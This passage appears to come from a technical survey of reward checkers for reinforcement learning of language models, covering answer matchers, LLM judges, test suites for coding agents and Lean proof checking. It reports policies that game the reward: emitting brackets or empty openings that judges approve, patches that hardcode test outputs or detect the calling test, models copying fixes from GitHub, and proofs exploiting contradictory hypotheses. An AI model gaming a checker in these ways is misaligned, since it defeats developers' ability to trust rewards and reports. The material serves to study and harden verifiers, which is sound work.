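The share of correct answers a checker rejects in training depends on how often the policy produces each rewrite, which these percentages don't take into account. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead tested checkers on real responses to problems from four training collections. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 200. On responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, three rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, but their average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, so they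 rejected 7 to 14% of the correct answers. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference was π/4.

Recall was lowest on the hardest collection, at 0.78 to 0.88, and lower for strong models than for weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower recall for strong models to complex problems that only those models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. All four collections consist of problems with short answers, and most were chosen to be easy to check. Gupta and Joshi report that recall fell to 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions in a later version of the study.

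Xu and colleagues examined a much larger set of 226,000 boxed answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, all of which a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

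The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The model made four attempts at each of about 250,000 problems, and the checker rejected about 226,000 of those attempts, so it accepted at most about 774,000. Because it rejected 87,000 correct answers, its false-negative rate was at least 87 / (774 + 87), or about 10%. This is consistent with the recall figures of Huang and colleagues.

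### A second opinion on rejected answers

Because the rules are almost always right when they accept, a developer can keep their acceptances and ask a language model only about the rejections. Let *a* be the share of wrongly rejected answers that the model accepts, and *b* the share of rightly rejected ones that it accepts. The error rates of the combination are

$$\rho^-_{\text{new}} = \rho^-(1-a), \qquad \rho^+_{\text{new}} = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+)\,b$$

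The second opinion can therefore only reduce false negatives and only increase false positives. With a false-negative rate of 7% and *a* = 0.86, the combination wrongly rejects about 1% of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues tested several models in this role. The table averages their results over the four collections, again for responses from the 32B model. They fine-tuned the version in the third row themselves.

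| Checker | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Recall after rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 99.5 | 92.9 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.5 | 76.1 | 95.7 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to compare answers | 97.9 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| xVerify-3B | 99.3 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 99.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |

Other researchers had trained the last two models specifically to match answers. Even when used alone, both recognise more correct answers than the rules do. The model without this training misses a quarter of correct answers when used alone, partly because it reasons too much about simple cases, but it is useful after the rules have handled those.

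When used in the reward, the untrained model did at least as well as the best answer matcher. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with math-verify alone averaged 55.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The average was 58.3 with the untrained model as a second opinion and 57.8 with General-Verifier. These scores came from rule-based grading. When GPT-4o graded the benchmarks, the scores were 58.4, 60.4 and 60.0, so the untrained model's gain over math-verify alone fell from about three points to two. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gain is 2.3 points in the later version of the study, with 25.7% more training time.

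Xu and colleagues built TinyV, which applies the same idea with less computation. It has 1.5 billion parameters and answers "True" or "False" without reasoning first. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers, and ran it only when Prime Verifier rejected a response. This added 6% overhead to training. The table shows the scores of two policies on four benchmarks.

| Policy | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
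|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| | with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| | with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to compare. On the other three benchmarks, TinyV raised the average by 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The training problems were also ones where the rules had rejected correct answers. A developer whose answers are mostly plain numbers should expect a smaller gain. Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts a wrong answer.

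### Letting a model do all the matching

A developer can also drop the rules and have a model compare every answer with the reference. Yan and colleagues tested this on their 2,000 responses and on a harder set of 1,000, chosen because five general models split three to two on them.

| Checker | Normal set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0 | 83.1 |
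| CompassVerifier-3B | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |

The hard set favors strict checkers. A program that rejected every response would score 70.9%, because that share of the responses is wrong, and GPT-4o scores barely higher. Qwen3-32B was one of the five models whose disagreement defined the set, so its low score there is partly a result of how the set was chosen. CompassVerifier-3B, a small model trained to match answers, still does well on both sets, and it takes far less compute to run than the large general models.

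General models had trouble with unsimplified equations and with answers containing several values, which they sometimes rejected because the order differed from the reference answer. They also depend heavily on the reference. Without it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the normal set fell from 94.0% to 75.8%.

Higher accuracy on such a test improves training only modestly. Gupta and Joshi cite a gain of 0.8 points when xVerify replaced math-verify as the reward. But in training runs by Yan and colleagues, judge models with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it was at the start, while those with 92% or more improved it.

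### Approval of empty and meaningless answers

Accuracy on ordinary responses also does not show whether a policy can fool the checker. The fine-tuned checker in the table from Huang and colleagues was more accurate than the model it came from, but the policy learned to exploit it. At about step 450, the training reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o, which graded a sample of 1,000 responses at each checkpoint, found no matching improvement. The policy's benchmark scores then collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with a single bracket or a long string of random characters. In one case, the checker reasoned that the bracket stood for a set containing the reference answer and accepted the response.

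The second-opinion arrangement did not prevent this, because the rules rejected the meaningless answers, which then went to the model. In a separate test, the fine-tuned checker approved 29.5% of answers that consisted only of empty symbols, up from 23.6% before fine-tuning. The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without reasoning first, approved 0.2%. Training with the original checker did not collapse despite its high approval rate, so a developer cannot tell from the rate alone whether a policy will find the weakness.

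Large general models can also approve replies that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases. They then gave several judges questions and reference answers from five collections, along with ten replies that were each blank, a punctuation mark or a stock opening. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of these replies, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

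Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%. Giving the judge only the response and the reference, without the question, helped more. On MATH, this lowered the larger model's rate from 78.7% to 2.8%. However, the judge needs the question to assess some answers, such as 45° when the reference is π/4.

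Training on examples of the failure worked best. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge approved 0.1% of the empty replies, and on ordinary answers it still agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. They did not train a policy against this judge, so it is unclear whether a policy would find other replies that the judge wrongly approves.

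### Checking the reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject every correct attempt and accept only attempts that reach the same wrong value. A reference can also be incomplete, for instance if it gives only one root of an equation that has two.

The easiest way to audit a checker is to have it compare each reference answer with itself. Xin cites Hugging Face as reporting that one standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers in such a test. If a checker can't match a reference answer with an identical string, the developer should repair the parser or drop the problem.

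Finding references that are readable but wrong takes more work, and the rejected attempts are a good place to start. The two language models that reviewed rejections for Xu and colleagues also found three questions with wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad references. But 16.4% of these answers were correct, and had been marked wrong because the original reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked in that experiment. A correction to the training procedure failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

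A developer can have several strong models solve the problems and prioritize for review those where the models agree with each other but not with the reference answer. A person should decide whether the reference is wrong in each case, because models can make the same mistakes, and automatically replacing the reference with their answer would teach the policy to repeat them.

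## Building a test suite that can serve as a reward

If a test's expected result is right, failing the test proves a program wrong, but passing it proves only that the program handles that one input. An answer checker needs one reference answer per problem, but a program has to work on every valid input, and a developer can usually test only a few.

### A wrong program that passes

In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Suppose the policy's function leaves out the exception:

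```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024)
assert not is_leap(2023)
assert is_leap(2000)
assert not is_leap(1900)
```

The first three tests pass. The fourth fails because the function returns `True` for 1900, which is divisible by 4. Without the fourth test, the function would earn the full reward.

The four tests still don't make a complete suite. A function that includes the exception but has 200 in place of 400 passes all of them:

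```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 200 == 0)
```

This version wrongly treats 1800 as a leap year. A test for 1800 would catch both errors, so it is better than the test for 1900.

Adding random inputs is a weak substitute for choosing good ones. If a program is wrong on a share *p* of the inputs, the probability that it passes *n* tests with independent random inputs is

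$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n$$

The first function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so it would pass 100 random tests 47% of the time. The second is wrong for 1 year in 400 and would pass 78% of the time.

A program can also pass any finite test suite by storing the expected results in a table. Reading the code instead of running it can't always settle whether a program is correct, because no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. This is Rice's theorem, which *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites. The practical aim is a suite that rejects the wrong programs the policy is likely to write.

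### More inputs for short functions

The standard early demonstration that tests can be too weak comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced EvalPlus, a system for generating test inputs. A language model writes some inputs, and a program then mutates them to produce many more. Running a reference solution on the inputs gives the expected outputs. EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' measured success rates by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%. Most of the extra tests turned out to be redundant, since a version with 47 times fewer tests caught wrong programs about as well.

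The generated tests are only as reliable as the reference solution, and 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. A bigger suite can also reject correct programs. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, averages 3.1 tests per problem, and its EvalPlus version averages 105.4. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 48% of them as wrong. The extra tests can fail a correct program on an input the problem statement doesn't cover, as the empty list did for `largest`. A developer who enlarges a suite should therefore read a sample of the newly rejected programs.

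### Turning a merged change into a task

A coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, works on whole repositories with thousands of functions. Writing suites for them by hand would take far too long, so developers reuse tests from real projects. On GitHub, someone reports a problem in an issue, and a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that often contains both a fix and new tests. The Qwen Team, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, turns such changes into training tasks with a procedure that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe in detail:

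1. They collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, dropped very large ones and ones without tests, and gave priority to those linked to an issue. About one million remained.
2. A language model splits each change into a fix patch and a test patch. A patch is a list of edits to files.
3. A building agent starts from the repository as it was before the fix, applies the test patch, installs the necessary software in a container (an isolated environment that anyone can recreate) and writes a script that runs the tests.
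4. The agent runs the script on the old code and again with the fix patch applied. The script must fail the first time and succeed the second time. If it doesn't, the agent revises it, for up to 100 turns.
5. A language model inspects the script and rejects it if it only searches the source files for certain text.

In training, the policy gets the issue and the old code, and the reward depends on whether the script succeeds on the policy's version of the repository.

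The last step is necessary because a script can fail before the fix and succeed after it just by searching the code for certain text. Suppose a project contains the first `is_leap` function, and the fix adds the condition `year % 400 == 0`. A script that searches the file for `% 400` fails on the old code and succeeds on the new. It would also succeed on the old code if someone added a comment containing `% 400`. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 built a script that told the two versions apart in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection.

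Letting the agent test and revise its scripts raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on one set of held-out pull requests. In the full run, 75.9% of the candidates became usable tasks. Adding some pull requests that had no linked issue brought the total to 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories.

The environment must not contain the solution either. The Qwen Team removes later commits from the repository's history, because they may include the fix, and blocks network access for tasks that don't need it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark's grading script also undoes any changes to the tests before running them, so a policy gains nothing by editing them.

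If a test suite fails before the fix and passes afterwards, the reward is attainable. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the suite may still reject some correct fixes or accept incorrect ones.

### Wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily a wrong patch can pass the tests. The audit covers 49 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from Python projects. The attacker, a language model, saw the issue, the tests and usually the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It wrote up to three patches per task, meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counts as leaky if a passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix on any of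 these inputs. The stricter count in the last column considers only differences on inputs that the issue mentions.

| Attacker | Leaky tasks (%) | Leaky on a case in the issue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0 | 10.2 |

Some patches were blatant. One returned the fixed value `b'memoryview'`, another set security options only for the exact file names used in the test, and a third checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside two of the tests.

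The first version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and surveys still cite figures close to it. That version counted every passing patch that was meant to be wrong, without checking whether it was actually wrong. On three of the 14 supposedly leaky tasks, the only passing patches were the real fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 31% of its passing "wrong" patches matched the reference apart from trivial differences. An audit of this kind has to compare patches with the reference before counting them.

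In R2E-Gym, a collection made for training, between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks that Rajan could assess were leaky. Both samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks come from only two projects. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker, so they measure what a suite permits, and an ordinary policy may write patches that exploit the leaks much less often.

Rajan also checked patches from agents trying to solve the task, taken from a public training set that includes only patches that passed the test suite. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 60.7% behaved differently from it on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case described in the issue. A language model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes and most of the remaining differences as harmless, such as a different order of results. No person labelled these cases, and a second model classified 10.1% as wrong fixes.

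Zhang and colleagues found a higher rate in SWE-Gym, another training collection, where at least 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that worked both before and after the reference fix. This rule misses incomplete fixes. The two studies used different tasks, models and definitions of a wrong patch, so the gap between 7% and 26% doesn't show that one collection has better tests.

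### Repairing a leaky suite

One remedy is to have a language model write a test that the wrong patch fails. When Rajan tried this, 65 of 105 generated tests (61.9%) also failed on the reference fix. A closer look at six bad tests found plain mistakes, including a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of what the documentation described. Adding such a test to the suite would cause it to reject correct fixes.

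A model judge could not tell good tests from bad ones. In a run without an execution check, it classified 7 of 8 leaky tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

A developer should therefore run each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. Using this rule, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the public training set. Zhang and colleagues also required the test to pass on every patch that nobody has labelled as wrong, which makes the test less likely to depend on some detail of the reference fix.

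Even a sound repair to a test suite mostly covers errors someone has already found. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of their 512 training tasks, and the new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a later sample of patches. Training with the extra tests did not detectably change scores on held-out tasks, though the suites used for scoring also accept some wrong patches.

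### Tests for requirements missing from the task

Tests from a pull request can also be too strict, because the programmer wrote them to check one particular change, while the policy sees only the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two ways this happens.

One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add type hints to generated diagrams. The reference fix happened to introduce a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A working solution that uses a different function name fails at the import, before the tests check anything. OpenAI calls such tests "narrow."

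The other example comes from SymPy, the algebra library. The original pull request fixed three separate problems in one function, but the task describes only one. OpenAI calls the tests wide because they cover all three, and a policy that fixes only the described problem will fail.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common such faults are in SWE-Gym. Two language models rated every check in the tests that should pass once the reference fix is applied. For each suspicious check, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the relevant detail, then ran the tests on it. If the tests rejected a fix that the model considered reasonable, the task counted as flawed. By this standard, the tests for 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) reject correct fixes.

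That figure may be somewhat high, since language models decided which fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers examined 45 suspicious checks without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that the check depended on something neither the issue nor the repository settled.

One such test comes from a task in the data library pandas. The task is to add a warning when someone uses an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original project. In one GRPO group, all eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed. Four others failed solely because of their wording. Those four get a negative advantage, so training makes a reasonable fix less likely.

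The simplest repair is to add the missing requirement to the issue. In a task from Moto, a library for testing cloud software, adding one sentence raised the number of passing attempts from zero to seven out of eight. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit without giving away the solution, and Zhang and colleagues removed the other tasks.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Careful human screening did not remove these faults. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

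The first of OpenAI's two reasons was faulty tasks. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The tests or the description had serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks: 35.5% of all those audited had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other problems.

The second reason was that models had seen the tasks in their training data. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some reference fixes or task descriptions word for word. Having seen a task also helps a model pass faulty tests. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

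The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the announcement. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that it had reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026, which means the leading system failed 15 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found about 82 faulty tasks, so that system must have passed at least about 67 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve from their descriptions. Some of these solutions may be good guesses, but many were likely remembered.

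OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The faults include narrow tests, wide tests, misleading task descriptions, and tests that accept incomplete fixes.

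The benchmark's maintainers released a second version in October, after engineers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 tasks. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the new version and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security option that rejected only the two dangerous arguments used in the tests. Even after the engineers' work, many suites were still open to a deliberate attack, and nobody can give 800,000 training tasks that much attention.

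### Screening tasks with a quality judge

For large collections of tasks, the Qwen Team uses a model judge that grades the task instead of the policy's attempts. The judge works inside the task's container, where it can read files and run commands, and it may also see the reference fix. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt, and whether the tests match the instruction or are stricter or more lenient.

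Some tasks are badly flawed. One task's entire instruction is "do-while loop", but its tests also require an unrelated operator. Another task's instruction refers to a private chat channel. A third task concerns a project that fails to load when an optional library is missing, but its tests check only plasma physics calculations. A fourth task's test expects output with a spelling mistake, so a program that spells the message correctly fails.

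The Qwen Team compared the judge's verdicts, each decided by a majority of three votes, with human labels. The table shows the precision and recall for approving a task.

| Judge | Clear instruction: precision, recall (%) | Matching tests: precision, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 97.3, 92.2 | 74.0, 78.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 95.5, 92.2 | 73.5, 76.6 |
| Qwen-Max with examples | 100, 85.7 | 78.7, 78.7 |
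| Qwen-Max with examples and the reference fix | 100, 83.1 | 75.9, 87.2 |

The judge reliably recognises clear instructions. It has more difficulty deciding whether the tests match, because it has to work out which behaviour they cover. Even in the best settings, people rejected more than a fifth of the tasks whose tests the judge had approved. The last two rows are too close to show which setting is better. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark in which only 47 tasks have matching tests, so one task would change the recall by about two points.

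Filtering with the judge still helped. An internal model that the Qwen Team trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Pro and on a benchmark with several programming languages than a model trained without the filter. The two models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen Team shows these results only as training curves, so the size of the gain is hard to estimate.

Zhang and colleagues give exact figures for their more expensive audit. They trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each of four sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks. The table shows the average percentage of held-out tasks solved.

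| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on the audited tasks did better than training on the original ones, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The results of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two than any run on the original ones.

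The third row shows that a common shortcut, dropping the tasks that the policy never solves, gave no overall gain. In the original set, 74% of these tasks had tests that reject correct fixes, but they rarely affected training because a group of eight failures produces no update. The shortcut keeps the more harmful flawed tasks, which are the ones the policy sometimes solves. A task on which every attempt fails is still worth auditing before the developer dismisses it as too hard, because in SWE-Gym the cause was more often a faulty test than difficulty.

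A full audit runs alternative fixes for every suspicious check, but relying on a single model's ratings without running anything may work nearly as well. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the verdicts matched the full audit's on 91% of tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95% for GPT-6.1 Sol. They did not train a policy on tasks selected this way.

### Fuzzing the checker before training

Before a long training run, a developer should also attack the script that computes the reward. Fuzzing means running software on many awkward inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. For a checker, the inputs are responses that the developer already knows to be right or wrong. Ray divides the work into five stages:

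1. Choose some tasks with known solutions.
2. Generate responses for each kind of fault the checker might miss, and label them as right or wrong.
3. Run each response through the checker and through a stricter version of it.
4. Save every pair of verdicts.
5. Calculate the error rates and inspect the responses that only the stricter version rejected.

For code, Ray's wrong programs include ones that store the expected results of the visible tests, print the expected text instead of returning it, run forever, have the wrong function name or fail on an unusual input. A deliberately careless checker, which accepted printed text as a result, passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the value lowered this to 26, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero. Checking function names and setting a time limit made no further difference in this experiment, although a real checker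 needs a time limit to stop programs that run forever.

A checker that accepts none of the wrong responses in a collection has been tested only on the faults that someone thought to generate. The collection also needs correct responses, written in several styles. Ray ran an existing validator for structured data on 80 wrong responses, and it accepted none of them because it had failed to read any. It would presumably have rejected correct responses in the same form too.

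To start fuzzing a repository task, the developer can submit three patches that should fail: an empty patch, one that only adds comments, and one that returns the values in the tests. The reference fix should pass every time the script runs, since a test that depends on timing or chance adds random errors to the reward. A language model can then attack the suite, as in Rajan's audit, and the developer can compare every patch that passes against the reference fix.

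When a script grades a file of results rather than a program, a developer can corrupt correct results in known ways and check whether the script rejects them. Rajan did this without a language model for 40 scientific tasks, by scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows and deleting values. Five of the 40 scripts accepted clearly wrong results. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the other values were missing. Attacks by a language model on the same benchmark had not exposed any of the five faults.

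## Using a formal proof checker as the reward

A formal proof has to cover every case in the theorem, whereas a test suite tries only a few inputs. A proof checker such as Lean therefore almost never accepts a wrong proof. However, someone has to translate the original problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof of the resulting theorem still receives the full reward.

### How Lean checks a proof

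A Lean theorem, as noted earlier, is a type, and its proof is an expression of that type, called a term. This theorem says that if "p and q" holds, then so does "q and p":

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Here `h` is the assumed proof of `p ∧ q`, from which `h.left` gives a proof of `p` and `h.right` gives a proof of `q`. `And.intro` combines a proof of `q` and a proof of `p` into a proof of `q ∧ p`. Lean works out the type of the expression after `:=` and compares it with the type the theorem declares. If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the expression would have type `p ∧ q`, and Lean would reject it.

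People and models seldom write such terms by hand. They usually call tactics, which are programs that construct the term:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers. It searches for a proof and passes the resulting term to the kernel, the part of Lean that does the final check. A bug in `omega` may make the search fail, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

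*Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel is small enough that other programmers have rewritten it. Lean's developers (2026) list a reference kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

When a sound kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms the proof uses. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice).

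### From a problem to a reward

Training with a proof checker takes five steps:

1. A person or a language model translates each problem into a formal statement and leaves the proof blank.
2. The policy reads the statement and writes several proofs.
3. A script attaches each proof to the original statement and runs Lean with a time limit.
4. A proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it without `sorry` or forbidden axioms, and 0 otherwise.
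5. GRPO or a similar method updates the policy.

Translating a problem into a formal statement is awkward when the problem asks for a number, because "find the sum of the primes below 20" contains no claim to prove. The translator can put the reference answer into the statement ("the sum is 77"), which turns the calculation into a proof exercise. Alternatively, the policy can supply the number and prove it correct.

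DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a well-documented example from 2025. According to DeepSeek's paper, the general model DeepSeek-V3 first split hard theorems into smaller lemmas, which a small prover with 7 billion parameters then proved. DeepSeek joined the lemma proofs into full proofs, paired them with DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning, and trained the policy to imitate the results. It then trained the policy with GRPO, using 32 attempts per theorem and a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Early in this training, DeepSeek also penalised proofs that left out the planned lemmas.

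The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem, and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. On PutnamBench, which draws on a hard university competition, it solved 49 of 658 problems.

Provers have since become much stronger. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, reports that its AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam competition by the end of the competition, and the other four within days. AxiomProver is a team of agents rather than a single trained policy, so its results don't show how much the reward contributed.

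### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Take the problem "A sequence has smallest period 6. Prove that its terms number 100 and number 4 are equal." A translator might write

```lean
theorem period_six (f : Nat → Nat)
    (hper : ∀ n, f (n + 6) = f n)
    (hmin : ∀ m < 6, ¬ ∀ n, f (n + m) = f n) :
    f 100 = f 4 :=
  False.elim (hmin 0 (by decide) (fun _ => rfl))
```

The hypothesis `hper` makes the sequence repeat every 6 terms, and `hmin` is meant to rule out any smaller period. But `m` can be 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so every sequence has period 0 and none can satisfy `hmin`. The proof in the last line derives a contradiction from `hmin` alone.

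Lean correctly accepts the proof because no sequence satisfies the statement's conditions, which makes the statement vacuously true. The same line would also prove `f 100 = f 5`, which is false for the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, 1 and so on. Adding the condition `0 < m` to `hmin` fixes the statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports contradictory hypotheses in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. If some attempts during training prove such a statement from the contradiction while others try to prove the intended theorem and fail, GRPO reinforces the exploit, and the policy learns to look for contradictory hypotheses.

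A formal statement can also be consistent but too weak. Translators drop parts of a problem, such as the instruction to determine when an inequality becomes an equality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe what happened with number 124 in a database of problems by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean proofs, also found formalisations that added hypotheses or narrowed the conclusion.

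Other mistakes make the statement false. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's arithmetic causes similar errors because it gives every operation a value. Dividing by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. The statement "x / x = 1 for every real x" is therefore false in Lean. Every attempt to prove a false statement fails, which uses computing time but produces no update.

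### Counting faulty statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used benchmarks. Their programs look for counterexamples, hypotheses that contradict each other and risky operations. For example, a division triggers a warning unless the program can prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero. The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked demonstration of the fault.

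| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Demonstrated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, range over seven versions | 244–488 | 37–193 | 0–13 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The total of 4,833 is a count of warnings, not faulty problems. It covers 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, one problem can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed 35% of them without dismissing any fault that the researchers had confirmed. Half of the 398 demonstrated faults (199) come from the use of an unproved axiom in ProverBench.

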